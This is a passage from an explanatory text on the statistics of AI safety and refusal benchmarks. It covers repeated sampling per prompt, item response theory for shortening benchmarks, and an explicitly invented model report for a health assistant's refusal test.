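Official guidance on these choices is still provisional. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of AI 800-2, which covers how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version seems to have appeared by early October. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a network of AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, builds on the draft. It recommends calculating the number of items in advance, running each item several times and reporting standard errors or intervals, but it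 deals mainly with capability tests and excludes refusal tests.

One of its suggestions is a rule of thumb that evaluators use 70 to 80 percent of the items to adjust prompts and settings, and keep the other 20 to 30 percent for the reported result. A benchmark of 1,000 items might then supply only 200 for the final score, which raises the margin of error for a model scoring 90 percent from 1.9 to 4.2 percentage points.

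### Repeating each item

Collecting several responses to the same request shows how reliably a model handles it. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models and collected 20 responses to each prompt, five at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance goes into a model's choice of words. A language model labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response's label matched the most common label among the 20 in 92.5 percent of cases. The rate was 98.7 percent at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1.

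A benchmark with one response per prompt need not be off by 7.5 points, because some single responses look safer than the model usually is and others less safe, and these errors tend to cancel out in the average. The most common verdict is a worse basis for a safety score. A prompt that gets 11 refusals and 9 harmful answers would count as refused, although nearly half of the users who sent it would get a harmful answer. Evaluators who repeat items should therefore report the share of responses that fail.

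The instability was concentrated in certain kinds of request. Of the 112 prompts that Larsen's keyword search linked to copyright, 89 percent were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 verdicts agreed), but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Part of the instability comes from the judge. When Larsen replaced the judge, the share of prompts with at least one differing verdict fell from 32 to 27 percent for the same model.

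Larsen recommends one response at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling temperatures. Those numbers are for matching the majority verdict and are far too small for finding rare failures. Testing at temperature 0 to avoid repeats can also hide failures. Miller warns that lowering the temperature may change the average score as well as the noise. In the simplest case, a model that gives a harmful reply 40 percent of the time at the product's normal setting would give a safe one every time at temperature 0.

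Broadwater has proposed Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, which samples many more responses per prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), which describes about 90 prompts, reports that models with similar scores on a few responses can have substantially different failure rates over many. A second account, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), describes about 225 prompts, with 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. In a preliminary run with 100 responses per prompt, the failure rate of a small Gemma model rose from 5.5 percent at temperature 0 to 7.6 percent at temperature 1.

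The second account's argument that testing with few responses substantially underestimates the risk holds for the share of prompts that ever fail, but not for the average failure rate. If every prompt fails 5 percent of the time, one response per prompt will show failures on about 5 percent of prompts, and 20 responses per prompt will show at least one failure on about 64 percent, but the failure rate per response is 5 percent in both cases. The planned numbers of responses also make it misleading to compare the share of prompts that ever fail across temperatures, because a failure that occurs in 1 percent of responses has a 63 percent chance of appearing among 100 responses but only an 18 percent chance among 20. Broadwater also notes that repeated responses may not be fully independent, which would make the calculated intervals too narrow.

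If a new item cost no more than another response, new items would always be the better way to estimate an average. But items need writers and expert labels. If a new item costs $c_1$ and each response, including grading, costs $c_2$, the most precise design for a given budget uses

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2}\cdot\frac{E}{V}}$$

responses per item. With the values above, where $E$ is twice $V$, an item that costs 50 times as much as a response justifies ten responses.

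### Cutting a benchmark down

Designers can also save money by running fewer of the items they already have. The safest way is to draw a random sample within each stratum, because every item keeps a known inclusion probability. Other methods use the results of earlier models to pick the most informative items, usually with item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing. In its two-parameter version, the chance that a model handles item $j$ safely is

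$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's overall safety, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. When $\theta = b_j$, $P_j$ is one half. The information an item provides about $\theta$ is $a_j^2 P_j(1-P_j)$, so the most useful items have high discrimination and a difficulty close to $\theta$.

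*tinyBenchmarks* (Polo et al., 2024), an early application to language models, used a small set of selected items to estimate scores on full benchmarks such as MMLU. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. Most of them did worse than simply running the new model on a random sample of items and using regression to predict its results on the rest. All the existing methods worked best when the new model resembled the earlier ones. When the new model was more accurate than all the earlier models, none of these methods consistently beat its average score on a random sample. Zhang and colleagues' own correction did, but only modestly.

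Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the approach to six safety benchmarks, using results from 29 to 82 models. In each of 70 to 100 random splits, they set aside ten models and fitted the item parameters on the others. Their adaptive method chooses each item based on the model's previous responses. They measured success by the rank correlation between the short test and the full benchmark. The table shows the number of items at which the adaptive method first reached a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation for a random sample of the same size.

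| Benchmark | All items | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The adaptive method's savings range from 80 to 99.9 percent on the five benchmarks where it reached the target. It never reached the target on SafetyBench, where a random sample needed about 556 items to do so. Even on AIR-Bench, a random sample of 38 items reached 0.93, compared with 0.94 for the adaptive method.

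A rank correlation of 0.90 still permits noticeable mistakes. Swapping two models that are three places apart in a ranking of ten gives a correlation of 0.89. The results also don't show how far the estimated safety rates were from the true ones, and six replies are too few to distinguish a model that refuses 80 percent of harmful requests from one that refuses 90 percent. Spagliardi and colleagues chose the test models at random from the same pool, so they did not test the harder case in which Zhang and colleagues found that such methods fail.

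For safety, the choice of items is a bigger problem than the error in ranking. Spagliardi and colleagues first discarded items whose results had a variance of 0.01 or less, to build fixed subsets that work for every model. With at most 82 models, these are the items on which all the models got the same result. An item about an overdose that every past model handled safely would be removed, so nobody would notice if the next model failed it. The selection formula is also more likely to pick items that some models pass and others fail. With equal discrimination, an item that 99 percent of comparable models pass provides about a twenty-fifth of the information of one that half of them pass. A single value of $\theta$ also can't represent a model that resists direct requests but has one unusual weakness.

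A short version of a benchmark is therefore reasonable for ranking similar models or for frequent checks during development. Before a release, designers should run the full set, or at least every item in the groups where a failure would be severe, plus a random sample of the rest.

### A model report

The following report describes an invented refusal benchmark and an invented health assistant.

| Entry | Content |
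|---|---|
| Target population | English-language health messages to the assistant in the last quarter of 2026 |
| Source | The first health message from each of 1,000,000 users in September 2026. The log omits temporary chats, attachments and later messages. |
| Sampling scheme | An automatic screen sorted the messages into three strata. The designers drew items at random within each. |
| Inclusion probabilities | 1 in 940 (no alarming words), 1 in 100 (alarming words, low risk score), 1 in 20 (high risk score) |
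| Label mix | Clinicians labelled 1,625 items harmless and 375 harmful. Weighted to the log, 0.95 percent are harmful. |
| Scoring | The assistant should answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. Partial help with a harmful request counts as an answer. |
| Responses | One per item, at the product's own settings |
| Groups | One message per user, no templates |

Results by stratum:

| Stratum | Messages in log | Items | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Correct |
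|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarming words | 940,000 | 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | no harmful items | 99.0% |
| Alarming words, low risk score | 50,000 | 500 | 45 of 475 | 5 of 25 | 90.0% |
| High risk score | 10,000 | 500 | 45 of 150 | 15 of 350 | 88.0% |

Weighted totals, with 95 percent intervals for the assistant and three shortcut baselines for comparison:

| System | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
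|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 1.5% (0.9 to 2.1) | 8.4% (3.9 to 13.0) | 98.4% (97.8 to 99.0) | 95.0% |
| Always answer | 0% | 100% | 99.05% | 50.0% |
| Always refuse | 100% | 0% | 0.95% | 50.0% |
| Refuse if the risk score is high | 0.3% | 26.3% | 99.45% | 86.7% |

The weighted totals come from the inclusion probabilities. The assistant answered 5 harmful items that each stand for 100 messages and 15 that each stand for 20. Together, these represent 800 of an estimated 9,500 harmful messages, or 8.4 percent. Without weights, the rate would be 5.3 percent. The results should list the two error rates before accuracy, because a system that always answers would have higher accuracy than the assistant.

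The report also needs a warning about the largest stratum. None of the 1,000 items sampled from it was harmful, but by the rule of three, up to 0.3 percent of its messages, or 2,820 in the log, could be. If the assistant answered all of those, its rate on harmful requests would be about 29 percent instead of 8.4 percent. If 10,000 items were drawn from that stratum and none was harmful, this upper figure would fall to about 11 percent.
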